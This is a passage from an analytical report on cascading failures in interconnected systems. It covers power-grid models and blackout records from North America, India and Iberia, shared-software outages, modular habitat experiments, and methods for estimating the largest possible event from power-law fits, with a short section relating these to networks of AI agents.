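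On each simulated day, demand fluctuates and some lines fail at random. The model then reroutes power over the remaining lines, cutting off customers only where it must. Each overloaded line fails with probability *p*₁, and the rerouting repeats until no more lines fail. The size of the blackout is the demand left unserved. Demand also grows by 0.005% a day, or just under 2% a year. After a blackout, the lines involved get a higher limit, and generating capacity rises when the margin over demand becomes too thin. According to *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020), these rules keep the simulated grid close to its critical capacity. Growing demand uses up spare capacity and the upgrades restore it, much as in Burridge's model.

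Carreras and colleagues built artificial grids of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 nodes, with about three links per node. They compared each larger grid with enough separate 100-node grids to match its number of nodes, such as 16 for the 1,600-node grid.

Blackouts were less frequent in the connected grid, because each customer had more generators to draw on and more routes to them. The average blackout cut off about the same share of demand in both cases. The separate grids had many more medium-sized blackouts but fewer very large ones. In the separate grids, the probability of a blackout fell roughly exponentially with its size. The connected grids showed signs of a power-law tail at 800 nodes and a clear one at 1,600.

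The hard ceiling on cascade size accounts for part of this difference. Each of the 16 separate grids carries about 6% of the demand, so a blackout that cuts off more than that requires more than one grid to fail on the same day by coincidence, whereas a single cascade can cut off that much in the connected grid.

### The optimal size and what it assumes

To weigh fewer blackouts against larger ones, Carreras and colleagues defined the cost of a blackout as the power lost multiplied by the duration. They had no direct data on durations, so they assumed that duration grows in proportion to the power lost, which makes cost grow with the square of the blackout's size. They then divided the total risk of the connected grid by that of the separate grids, and defined the optimal size as the one where this ratio is lowest.

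| Chance that an overloaded line fails (*p*₁) | Optimal size (nodes) | Size above which separate grids carry less risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.075 | 230 | about 500 |
| 0.037 | 332 | about 1,000 |
| 0.028 | 449 | not given |
| 0.018 | 656 | above 1,600 |
| 0.009 | 1,895 | above 1,600 |

The optimal size is roughly proportional to 1/*p*₁, so a more reliable grid can safely be larger. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the largest simulated grid had 1,600 nodes. Connection can still reduce risk beyond the optimal size. At *p*₁ = 0.037, the connected grid carried less risk than the separate ones until it had about three times the optimal number of nodes.

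The result depends heavily on the assumption that cost rises with the square of the power lost. If cost were proportional to the power lost, the connected grid would have been better at every size tested, because connection made blackouts rarer and left their average size unchanged. Ten blackouts that each cut off 1% of demand would then cost as much as one that cut off 10%. With squared costs, the large blackout costs ten times as much as the ten small ones together. The European failure records give some reason to doubt that cost rises this fast, because restoration time may have had a cutoff there and power lost did not. But a long blackout over a wide area may also do damage that lost energy doesn't capture, such as failures of water supply, which would make the true cost rise faster.

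### Objections to the optimal size

The press took the paper as advice to break up real grids. *Time to Rightsize the Grid?* (Fairley, 2014), a post for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, cites an NBC News article headlined "Researchers Suggest It's Time to Downsize Power Grid". Carreras told Fairley, "It's not possible to really make that statement," explaining that a node in the model does not necessarily correspond to one in a real grid. In many of the group's simulations of the western North American grid, one model node represents ten real ones on average.

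David Newman, the paper's second author, added that the simulated grids were idealized and uniform, while real ones mix voltage levels and branching patterns. He described 700–1,000 nodes, a narrower range than the paper's, as the optimum for "the artificial network we had constructed". The misreading did have some basis, because in a press release from AIP Publishing, the journal's publisher, Newman said that small grids have cheaper blackouts and suggested that fewer connected pieces might reduce the cost of failures to society.

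A more technical objection is that OPA uses a simplified calculation of power flow, the direct-current approximation. *The effect of HVDC lines in power-grids via Kuramoto modelling* (Benedek and Ódor, 2025) points out that this approximation cannot represent generators falling out of step with one another, which can itself cause a blackout.

Benedek and Ódor simulated dividing the European grid, using a map with 13,478 nodes and 18,393 lines. They replaced 36 Baltic seabed cables, about 0.2% of the lines, with high-voltage direct-current links, which carry power between two regions without synchronizing them. Then they cut a random line and counted how many others failed. If the new links carried a fixed amount of power, or switched abruptly between their limits in response to frequency differences, cascades were smaller at every level of power transfer tested. With smoother controls, cascades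 were smaller only up to a certain level of transfer. Dividing the grid therefore limited cascades in a model that includes the physics OPA leaves out. But in all cases, generator frequencies varied more across the divided grid than across the original one, a drawback OPA could not have shown.

A grid's blackout sizes may also have a power-law tail partly because a few cities are very large, regardless of how its lines are connected. In the model of *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, each node is a city with its own number of inhabitants, and blackout sizes are related to city sizes. The OPA grids had no such differences between cities, so the tail in those simulations must have come from the cascades.

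Carreras and colleagues suggested a compromise in which weak links join tightly connected regions, and Newman told Fairley that the team would study it next. Benedek and Ódor cite a 2025 study that applied OPA to the European grid and found that dividing the grid into regions joined by direct-current lines could reduce the risk of large blackouts at a reasonable cost.

### When each network needs the other

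*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models links that only make nodes depend on each other, unlike the outside links in the previous two models, which carry something useful. Each node has one partner in the other network, and if either fails, so does the other. The paper's example is a power grid whose stations need computers for control, while the computers need electricity. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest connected group in its own network.

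The simulation starts by removing a random share of nodes from one network, and their partners fail with them. This cuts off other nodes, whose partners also fail, and failures pass back and forth until they either stop or destroy both networks. Let *q* be the share of nodes that survive the first removal, *k* the average number of links per node within each network, and *P* the share still working at the end. For a single random network,

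*P* = *q*(1 − e^(−*kP*))

because a node must survive the removal and have at least one link to the working group. This has the same form as the earlier equation for the share of a system that a large cascade takes, but here it gives the share that remains. With two interdependent networks, a node needs a connection in both, so the bracket is squared:

*P* = *q*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

When *P* is small, the bracket is approximately *kP*. In the single network, *P* can therefore shrink smoothly to zero as *q* falls to 1/*k*. In the interdependent pair, the right-hand side is approximately *qk*²*P*², which is far smaller than *P* when *P* is small. No small positive value of *P* can satisfy the equation, so the system either keeps a large working part or loses everything.

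Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that the pair collapses when *q* falls below about 2.46/*k*. With four links per node, a single network keeps some working core until it has lost 75% of its nodes at random. The interdependent pair has more than a third of its nodes working after an initial loss of 38%, but none after a loss of 39%. In a finite system, the threshold spreads over a range whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. In simulations of 128,000 nodes with *q* just below the threshold, some runs kept a large working part and others collapsed completely.

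Networks with a few highly connected hubs, which tolerate random failures well when separate, did worse than uniform ones in this model. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails.

These collapses are as large as the system, so the worst event grows in direct proportion to the number of components. But they need a large initial shock unless the networks are already close to the threshold. The model also sets a very strict requirement for connectivity. The smaller of the two real grids used by Brummitt and colleagues averages 2.40 links per node, below the required 2.46, so a pair of random networks with that average would have no working core even before any failure.

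Later work relaxed the original model's rules. A later overview with almost the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), reports that the collapse is abrupt when the networks are strongly coupled, and that the working part shrinks smoothly when the coupling is weak. In *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components*, Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016) let small groups of nodes keep working after they lose contact with the largest group. The collapse was smooth if connected pairs could still function, but abrupt if a group needed at least three nodes.

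The spatial layout of the networks also affects whether the transition is abrupt. *Explosive Phenomena in Complex Networks* (2019), a review, reports that the transition is generally not abrupt when the networks resemble each other or are laid out in space, and that interdependence can even make it more gradual than in a single network. Di Muro and colleagues found that as they increased the maximum distance between a node and its partner on a grid, the system went from having no transition to a smooth one and then to an abrupt one. *Cascading Failures in Networks with Proximate Dependent Nodes* (2013) reports that close to an abrupt threshold, the size of the surviving part of a finite network can vary dramatically between runs. One observed event would therefore be a poor guide to how large the next could be.

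### Why the models disagree about moderate linking

| Model | What a link between networks does | What stays fixed | What starts a cascade | Effect of joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brummitt and colleagues | Carries load away and adds capacity | Share of load lost per move | One added grain | Fewer large cascades in each network up to a point, but larger ones overall |
| Carreras and colleagues | Offers new routes for power, and for overloads | Chance that an overloaded line fails, demand growth | Random line failures | Fewer blackouts, with more very large ones |
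| Buldyrev and colleagues | Makes a node fail if its partner fails | Number of nodes and links | Random loss of many nodes | Abrupt collapse after a smaller initial loss |

*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) distinguishes a connectivity link, which joins nodes in one network, from a dependency link, which makes one node fail with another. Dependency links can only do harm in these models because the partner supplies no spare capacity, so no number of them could be beneficial in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues. The links between networks in the sandpile model work like connectivity links. They help by carrying away load that could otherwise topple a network's nodes. Brummitt and colleagues therefore suggest that whether to connect depends on which kind of failure matters more.

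The disagreement with Carreras and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Both groups found that the worst events were larger in the joined system. The 70% reduction applies to one network's own large cascades, whereas the OPA results are for demand lost across the whole system. Carreras and colleagues also compared fully joined networks with separate ones, so their results don't show the effect of adding a few links.

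The sandpile rules also keep the branching ratio from rising when links are added. In the theory section the ratio did rise, because a failure had a fixed chance of crossing each link. If an arriving grain still toppled a node with probability 1/3 however many links the node had, 0.075 extra links per node would raise the ratio from 1 to 1.025 before losses, which is above the critical point. The benefit of moderate linking therefore depends on capacity growing in step with the number of links.

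### Which assumptions fit AI agents

The sandpile model suits excess work much better than it suits errors or malicious instructions. An overloaded agent that passes a request to an agent elsewhere no longer has to deal with it, so a moderate number of links could prevent large local failures. But an agent that forwards a false report still has it and can send copies to every agent it knows, so the calculation that keeps the total at 1 does not apply. Receiving messages from more sources may make an agent harder to mislead if it cross-checks them, but without such checks each new source is another way to mislead it.

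OPA's slow cycle of growth and repair seems likely to carry over to AI agents, because firms have reasons to give agents more work until something fails, and then to fix what failed. But while utilities upgrade the lines involved in a blackout, a developer can correct or introduce a fault in every copy of a model at once. The optimal sizes don't carry over, because they depend on the chance that an overloaded line fails and on squared costs, and neither has an established equivalent for agents.

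Dependency links describe an agent that cannot work without a particular cloud service or another agent's output. One-to-one dependence does not fit an agent that has a backup provider or whose tasks a person can take over. The rule that only the largest connected group works is also doubtful, since a hospital's scheduling system could function locally after losing contact with the rest of the network. Di Muro and colleagues' variant, in which small groups survive, is closer to that case.

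The first two models leave out common-cause failure because their triggers, random line failures and single grains of sand, are independent. The initial removal in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues can represent such a failure if a defect in a shared AI model disables a share of the agents at random. With four links per node and full mutual dependence, a defect that disabled 30% of the agents would leave about half of them working, while one that disabled 40% would cause the rest to fail too.

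## Records of blackouts and software outages in growing systems

In the simulations, joining networks made the worst failures larger. Real electricity grids allow a partial check of this result, because engineers joined them in stages and operators had to report failures. The relevant unit is the synchronous grid, in which all generators run at one frequency. A sudden shortfall of power anywhere in it shifts that frequency everywhere within seconds. Two grids linked only by direct-current lines count as separate because they do not share a frequency.

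### The Eastern and Western grids of North America

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, fitted power laws to blackout reports from 1984 to 2006. They treated the Eastern and Western interconnections separately because they are distinct synchronous grids. The Eastern grid carries several times as much load, so if size sets the cutoff, its power law should extend to larger blackouts.

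| Load lost per blackout | Western | Eastern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackouts in the record | 185 | 307 |
| Size at which the power law begins | 260 MW | 245 MW |
| Exponent *a* | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |
| Goodness of fit (above 0.1 is acceptable) | 0.68 | 0.04 |

The power law begins at about 250 MW in both grids. This may partly reflect the reporting rules, which required operators to report uncontrolled losses only of 300 MW or more, though some other events had lower thresholds. The Eastern grid has a smaller exponent, so large blackouts make up a larger share of its total. According to the fitted curves, about 3% of Eastern blackouts exceed 10,000 MW, compared with 1.5% of Western ones.

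The difference is in the direction a size effect predicts, but it is weak evidence because the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents touch and the Eastern fit fails the test. Carreras and colleagues attribute that failure to a shortage of large blackouts. When they counted customers without power instead of load, both fits passed, and each exponent (0.92 and 0.84) was well within the other's error range.

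Neither grid has ever had a total blackout. The largest Western blackout in the record cut off 30,390 MW, about a fifth of the roughly 150,000 MW that a total blackout would cut off. Carreras and colleagues therefore say that the data cannot show what the distribution of blackout sizes looks like near that limit. Total blackouts may be possible but too rare to have happened yet, or they may be extremely unlikely.

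A rough calculation from the Western and Eastern fits shows that the blackout record provides little evidence about a cutoff. With the exponent fitted to 102 Western blackouts, a pure power law would put the largest at around 29,000 MW, almost exactly the size of the actual largest. The Western data therefore contain no sign of a cutoff up to a fifth of the grid. The Eastern fit would put the largest blackout at about 160,000 MW, but the actual largest, which hit the northeastern United States and Ontario in August 2003, cut off about 61,800 MW by the official count. A pure power law would produce a maximum that low about one time in nine, so the difference could be due to a cutoff or chance.

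The optimal grid sizes from the OPA simulations rest on the assumption that a blackout's cost grows with the square of the power lost. From the records, Carreras and colleagues now estimate that a blackout's duration grows only with the square root of the power lost, so its cost grows with the power lost raised to the power 1.5. A smaller penalty for large blackouts would make larger grids look better than the simulations suggested. Even so, Western blackouts above 1,000 MW carried more than ten times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the whole grid to the data multiplied the estimate for large blackouts by almost five, so the case for or against a big grid can depend on an event that nobody has observed.

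It is also unclear why blackout sizes follow a power law. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* (Weron and Simonsen, 2005) found that the gaps between North American blackouts varied more than independent random triggers would imply, and that blackouts were seasonal, and took this as a reason to doubt the sandpile as a model of power grids. Carreras and colleagues answer that random triggers fit the gaps well if their rate drifts slowly over the years. They add that the timing of triggers depends on what hits the grid and doesn't show how far a failure spreads. This reply seems right, but answering the objection doesn't establish that either grid operates near its critical point.

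### India, July 2012

India had five regional grids in 2012. The Northern, Western, Eastern and North-Eastern grids formed one synchronous grid, while the Southern grid exchanged power with it over asynchronous links.

On the night of 30 July, the Northern region was importing about 15% of its power. Outages had left a single 400-kilovolt circuit, from Bina through Gwalior to Agra, as the only main alternating-current route from the Western region. The government's Enquiry Committee (2012) found that at 02:33 a protective relay disconnected the Bina–Gwalior line because of its heavy load, although the line had no fault. The *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012* (2012), a preliminary account for the electricity regulator, puts the flow on the Gwalior–Agra stretch just before the collapse at 1,055 MW, which was less than 3% of Northern demand.

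The imports then took a longer route through the Eastern region, and generators on the two sides began to oscillate against each other with growing strength. The lines between the Northern and Eastern regions tripped, which cut the Northern region off from the imports it relied on. The Northern region collapsed, losing about 36,000 MW.

The same line opened for the same reason at 13:00 the next day. This time the oscillation was centred inside the Eastern region, close to its border with the Western region, and the grid split there. That left the Eastern and North-Eastern regions on the same side of the split as the overdrawn North, and all three collapsed, losing about 48,000 MW. The second blackout was a third larger than the first because the same joined grid split in a different place.

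The blackouts cut off about 45% of the load on the synchronous grid on the first day and 66% on the second. Power Magazine reports that the Northern grid served more than 300 million people, and Power Line's *Grid Shock of 2012* (2012) estimates that the second blackout affected 600 million, about half the country.

The Western region survived both days because some of its generators tripped when the frequency rose, which brought supply back down to demand. The Southern region, a separate grid, had been importing power from the Eastern and Western regions, so it lost part of its supply on 31 July. It avoided collapse by automatically disconnecting some customers and adjusting the flow on its direct-current links.

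A few small islands, where a power station stayed connected to nearby customers, also kept running while the grid around them failed. One supplied about 900 MW in Kolkata, and another supplied about 250 MW in Delhi on the first day. The Enquiry Committee recommended planning such islands in advance so that essential services keep their power.

The links also helped with the recovery. Power stations that burn coal or gas need outside electricity to start, and the Northern region got it from the Eastern and Western grids on the first day. On the second day, the Western and Southern grids supplied it. Operators restored the whole system within about thirteen and a half hours of the first blackout and eight and a half hours of the second.

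India connected the Southern grid synchronously at the end of 2013, which raised the maximum possible size of a cascade to nearly the whole country. No Indian blackout in the following ten years came close to the size of those in 2012.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 affected a much smaller share of its grid, cutting power to somewhat more than a tenth of the people connected to it. Spain and Portugal belong to the synchronous grid of continental Europe, which runs from Portugal to Turkey. Both countries' mainland systems went down completely. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports that the disruption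 outside the peninsula affected only a small area of southwestern France, very briefly.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes how the blackout spread. Starting at 12:32:57, three groups of generators in southern and western Spain disconnected within twenty seconds, removing about 2,000 MW of generation. Many of them had been absorbing reactive power, the part of the current that raises or lowers voltage without delivering energy, so the voltage rose. The higher voltage tripped more generators, which raised it further. Portugal had no disconnections until 12:33:18. A second later, frequency was falling across the peninsula, and the peninsula's generators were falling out of sync with the rest of Europe. At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

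Both countries' defence plans had started disconnecting customers automatically, but this could not stop the collapse because the problem was excess voltage. Disconnecting customers helps when generation is short, but it also lightens the load on lines, which pushes voltage up.

According to Enlit, the lines to France opened because their protection is designed to act when two parts of a grid fall out of step. So the boundary was set in advance, and it worked. In India the protection also separated the regions, but on the second day the split left two additional regions connected to the failing one.

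| Blackout | Load lost | Share of the synchronous grid | Where it stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India, 30 July 2012 | 36,000 MW | about 45% of load | Lines between the Northern and Eastern regions |
| India, 31 July 2012 | 48,000 MW | about 66% of load | Lines near the Eastern–Western border |
| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | 31,500 MW | somewhat over 10% of people | Lines between Spain and France |

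Joining systems made each blackout larger, at least for the regions that the failure reached. The cascade that took down Portugal started in Spain, and on the second day India's Eastern and North-Eastern regions went down with a Northern region that had drawn too much power. Joining the grids also changed how people ran them. The Northern region could cover a shortfall with power from its neighbours over a few lines, when it would otherwise have had to cut off customers earlier or build more power stations. In the sandpile simulations, too, most of the growth in the largest cascades came from the extra load that links added.

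None of the three blackouts reached the hard ceiling, and a grid's total size is a poor guide to how far they spread. The European grid is several times larger than India's was in 2012, yet its blackout was smaller both in megawatts and as a share of the grid. The spread depended on where the lines opened and whether the grid on each side of the break could then balance its own supply and demand.

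More links might not have prevented the Iberian blackout either. Damian Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling the capacity of the links would not have stopped it, The Sun Malaysia reported. That is plausible for a failure of voltage control, because a grid has to manage voltage near the problem, whereas it can import missing power from far away.

### Failures of shared software

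The largest software outages of recent years were mostly common-cause failures, in which a single fault reached many customers at once. The companies involved published these figures:

| Outage | Reach | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows machines | Faulty file available for 78 minutes, about ten days until 99% of machines were back |
| Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025 | One region, Northern Virginia | About 14½ hours |
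| Microsoft Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Worldwide | More than 8 hours |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Worldwide | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Customers with 28% of its web traffic | 25 minutes |

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the operating system. A defective configuration file crashed Windows machines when they loaded it, and many had to be repaired by hand. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed treatment. No crashed machine passed the fault to another, so the branching ratio among the machines was zero. They had all received the same file from CrowdStrike, and machines that were switched off during the 78 minutes it was being distributed were unaffected.

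Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines, which it described as less than 1% of all Windows machines. By that measure, the outage was tiny beside the Indian blackouts. But only Windows machines that ran CrowdStrike's software and were online at the time were at risk, and far more than 1% of those failed. Because large organisations are the main buyers of such software, a disproportionate number of the failed machines were ones that other people depended on.

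In both Cloudflare outages, a change spread quickly through the company's network and made its software fail. Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, filtering attacks and speeding up delivery. In November, a change to a database doubled the size of a file that the company copies to all its servers every few minutes. The file exceeded a limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed. In December, the company turned off an internal testing tool through a system that applies changes to the whole network within seconds, which triggered an old bug. Microsoft's outage also began with a faulty configuration change, this one to a service that distributes web traffic around the world.

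The Amazon outage combined a cascade with a common-cause failure. Two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service that many other Amazon services use. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them, and it was overwhelmed when it tried to reconnect to them all at once. This cascade caused most of the delay. For outside customers, though, the outage was a common-cause failure, since thousands of companies that had no dealings with one another went down together. An outage at an AI provider likewise combines a cascade inside the provider with a common-cause failure among its customers.

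Amazon divides its cloud into regions that are meant to fail separately, and the fault stayed in one of them, although some customers elsewhere had trouble because they relied on functions that ran in Virginia. A staged release can similarly contain a faulty update. A small group of machines gets the change first, and the supplier can stop the rollout if they fail. CrowdStrike sent its file to all eligible customers at once and afterwards promised staged releases. With a staged release, the size of the failure depends on how many machines have the change when somebody notices, so the supplier can choose the limit. Connecting the customers to one another would not change that limit, but moving more customers to the same supplier would.

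### Why the records don't isolate the effect of joining

All this evidence is observational, and it includes very few of the largest blackouts. Carreras and colleagues calculate how many years of records a reliable average requires. Western blackouts above 100 MW have a mean size of about 1,500 MW and a standard deviation of about 4,500 MW, and there are about five a year. The average of a single year's blackouts therefore has a standard deviation of about 2,000 MW, more than the true mean. Averaging over 50 years reduces that to 280 MW. If average blackout sizes were compared for the ten years before and after two grids joined, any difference would mostly be due to chance, and the largest blackout of each decade varies even more.

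Grids also change over 50 years, so a record from the 1990s does not include some kinds of blackout that happen now. The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by cascading overvoltage. It happened partly because many renewable generators did not adjust to changes in voltage. Demand grows too, so losing the same share of a grid means losing more megawatts in a later year.

Operators usually add relays, monitoring and emergency plans as they join grids, and add more after each failure, so the effects of connection and protection are hard to separate. India had a quiet decade after connecting its Southern grid to the rest of the country and making reforms prompted by the 2012 blackouts. The larger grid may be safer, the reforms may have offset a larger danger, or ten years may be too short to tell. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large blackouts in North America*, found that large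 blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006. Better equipment may have made no difference, or it may have offset the effect of running the grid closer to its limits.

The records are also biased against links between systems, because investigators write several hundred pages about a failure that spreads through a link, while a blackout prevented by a neighbour's spare power never enters a register of blackouts. In the OPA simulations, joined grids had fewer blackouts but more very large ones, and a list of famous blackouts can show only the increase in very large ones.

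No power grid has an identical counterpart that stayed separate and could serve as a control. That comparison requires systems outside infrastructure that are small enough to build several times.

### Experiments with modular habitats

Ecologists have tested directly whether dividing a network into modules contains a disturbance. A module is a group of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest, much like a region within a power grid. *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which hundreds of springtails (*Folsomia candida*, a tiny wingless soil animal) moved freely among small linked habitats in a laboratory. The researchers sharply reduced the population of one habitat, then used image recognition to count the animals in the others over time.

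*Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations* (Gilarranz, 2017) reports that in highly modular networks the impact of a disturbance did not spread beyond the targeted module. Habitats in the same module as the damaged one ended up with fewer animals than habitats in other modules that were the same number of links away. Distance alone would also weaken a disturbance, but it was equal in this comparison, so it does not explain the difference.

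In the accompanying simulations, a more modular network supported a smaller total population when there was no disturbance, because the animals had fewer routes to empty habitats they could colonise. The early laboratory results had shown no such loss. In the simulations, the protection from modularity outweighed this loss after even a small local disturbance.

A second group, Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues (2025), confirmed the containment in a field experiment on canopy-forming seaweed, reported in *Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks*. They set up three copies of a network with three modules each, using plots of intact canopy as nodes and strips of thinned canopy as links. They then cleared four plots in one module, which let a turf of low algae take hold and spread along the strips. The turf mainly invaded untouched plots in the same module. The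 field experiment had no non-modular network for comparison, so the finding that modular networks resist spread better than random ones comes from the researchers' accompanying model.

Sales-Pardo (2017), in a commentary on the springtail study, extends the idea to any networked system, including power grids and economies. The experiments support the claim that sparse links can contain damage, and they have the controlled comparison that blackout records lack. Extending the claim to power grids is harder to justify because failures spread differently there. A habitat that loses animals sends fewer migrants to its neighbours, which leaves them somewhat emptier but does not make them collapse and empty others in turn. A tripped line can overload the next one until it fails completely, and then a few links may be enough to carry the failure onward, as the single circuit at Gwalior did. The experiments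 also did not test whether the largest disturbance grows with the size of the network. The springtail study compared networks of the same size with different degrees of modularity, and the three seaweed networks were copies of one design.

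## Estimating the largest possible event from past events

The ecologists built several copies of their system. An analyst who cannot do that has to estimate the system's cutoff from past failures, by fitting a curve to their sizes and finding where the curve ends. Statisticians have good methods for fitting the curve, but finding its end is much harder because the largest events are the rarest. For data breaches, researchers estimated a limit when a breach fifteen times larger had already happened.

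### Fitting a power law with and without a cutoff

The method of Clauset and colleagues starts by choosing the lower threshold, *s*_min. For each candidate threshold, the analyst drops all smaller events, fits a power law to the rest, and measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The analyst then picks the threshold with the smallest gap. A threshold that is too low lets in events that don't follow the power law and distort the fit, while one that is too high discards usable data. In tests on artificial data, the method worked well with about 1,000 events above the threshold.

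The next step is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. For a pure power law with exponent *a* and *n* events *x*ᵢ above the threshold *s*_min, this gives

*a* = *n* / Σ ln(*x*ᵢ / *s*_min)

The standard error of an exponent *a* estimated from *n* events is about *a*/√*n*, so it is about 0.1 for 100 events and an exponent of 1. The older method of fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes can be very inaccurate. On 10,000 artificial data points with a true exponent of 1.5, one version of this method gave an estimate of 0.19.

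This calculation returns an exponent even if the data do not follow a power law. To check whether a power law is plausible, the analyst generates many artificial data sets from the fitted one, fits a new power law to each, and counts how many lie further from their own fit than the real data lie from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if 10% or fewer do. The Eastern interconnection's load losses failed this test.

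A power law that passes a goodness-of-fit test may still not be the best description of the data. The main alternatives are a power law with a cutoff and the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The log-normal has no maximum, but its tail falls more and more steeply. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the data are under two candidates and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The power law with a cutoff includes the pure power law as a special case, so it always fits at least as well. The analyst therefore has to check that the improvement is larger than an extra parameter would bring anyway.

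Clauset and colleagues ran these tests on 24 data sets. Six of them are relevant here:

| Data | Events above the threshold | Does a cutoff fit significantly better? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US blackouts, 1984–2002 | 59 | No (p = 0.38) |
| Wars, 1816–1980 | 70 | No (p = 0.19) |
| US wildfires, 1986–1996 | 521 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | 547 | No (p = 0.70) |
| Solar flares, 1980–1989 | 1,711 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
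| California earthquakes, 1910–1992 | 11,697 | Yes (p < 0.01) |

When a test on a small record finds no departure from a power law, that is very weak evidence that the power law is correct. For the blackouts, the tests could not rule out an exponential, which has no power-law tail. They could not rule out a log-normal in 23 of the 24 data sets. In artificial data sets of 100 or fewer events, data drawn from a log-normal or an exponential typically passed as a power law. Clauset and colleagues add that curves which fit equally well within the observed range can give enormously different predictions beyond it, where the largest possible event normally lies.

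### Why the fitted cap sits at the largest event

The cutoff in these tests is gradual. Extreme-value statisticians often use a sharp one instead, in which the power law stops dead at a maximum size ν, the cap:

P(size > *s*) = [(*s*_min/*s*)^*a* − (*s*_min/ν)^*a*] / [1 − (*s*_min/ν)^*a*]

Lowering the cap ν spreads the same total probability over a shorter range, which makes every observed event more probable. The likelihood therefore rises as ν falls, until ν reaches the largest event in the record. A lower cap would make that event impossible, so maximum likelihood always sets the cap at the largest observed event, whatever the true cap is. Maschberger and Kroupa (2009), in *Estimators for the exponent and upper limit, and goodness-of-fit tests*, point out that this estimate must be too low, since the real limit lies above the largest data point.

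A correction developed for astronomy gave estimates that spread around the true cap in simulations. For the massive stars in the cluster R136, it gave an upper limit of 143 ± 9 solar masses under one set of stellar models and 163 ± 9 under another. The two estimates differ by more than either error bar because the error bars cover only sampling variation, not errors in the data.

A cruder correction shows how sensitive such estimates can be to the largest observed event. On average, a share *n*/(*n* + 1) of the probability lies below the largest of *n* events. With 100 events, an exponent of 1 and a threshold of 1, we can set this share to 100/101 and solve for the cap, ν. The estimated cap is 98 if the largest event is 50, about 820 if it is 90, and 10,000 if it is 100. At 101 the estimate becomes infinite. Maschberger and Kroupa saw similar behaviour in a method that fits the curve of exceedance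 probabilities, which sometimes gave an extremely high limit when the data curved little at the top.

It is easier to calculate which caps the data exclude. Under a pure power law, the expected number of events larger than the largest one seen, *x*_max, is about *n* · (*s*_min/*x*_max)^*a*, and the chance of seeing none is *e* raised to minus that number. *On the Truncated Pareto Distribution with applications* (2008) describes this test. If the power law predicts two larger events, the chance of seeing none is 14%. By the usual 5% standard, the data then cannot exclude any cap, however high, because a finite cap makes the absence of larger events less surprising. The data give an upper limit on the cap only when the power law predicts about three or more larger events. For the Eastern interconnection's blackouts it predicts only about 2.2, so those data give no upper limit.

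Ignoring a cap that exists also causes errors. Maschberger and Kroupa found that it can make the estimated exponent considerably too high, so large events look too rare within the observed range. According to *Fitting tails affected by truncation* (2016), the standard extreme-value estimators are badly biased when the data have a cap, but an estimate of extreme sizes that allows for a cap loses little accuracy when there is none. Allowing for a cap is therefore the safer default, as long as nobody mistakes the fitted cap for a physical limit.

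### What a hundred events can show

Suppose that two systems have identical cascades with an exponent of 1 and a smallest size of 1, except that the cap is 1,000 in one and 100,000 in the other. An analyst has 100 events from one of them and doesn't know which. These figures follow from the formula above:

| | True cap 1,000 | True cap 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical (median) largest event among 100 | 127 | 145 |
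| Chance that no event among 100 exceeds 1,000 | 100% | 91% |
| Average event | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| Share of expected total damage from events above 1,000 | 0% | 40% |

The largest events from the two systems are nearly the same size, and a maximum-likelihood fit would typically put the cap at 127 or 145, both far too low. Nine times out of ten, the record from the second system contains nothing above 1,000. The analyst would need about 3,000 events to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one above that size.

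The average event differs by a factor of only 1.7, so the cap hardly matters to someone who budgets for ordinary losses. It matters a great deal to someone who has to survive the worst event, because 40% of the expected damage in the second system comes from events that the record probably won't contain.

The average event size depends more on the cap when the exponent is below 1. At an exponent of 0.5, it grows with the square root of the cap, so a cap 100 times higher makes the average event 10 times as large.

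### The data-breach study and Yahoo

*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) used these methods to estimate the largest possible breach of personal data. The study combined two public databases and analyzed the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records that became public between January 2007 and April 2015. These were fewer than a tenth of all breaches but accounted for 99% of the exposed records. The study excluded the almost 40% of database entries that gave no size.

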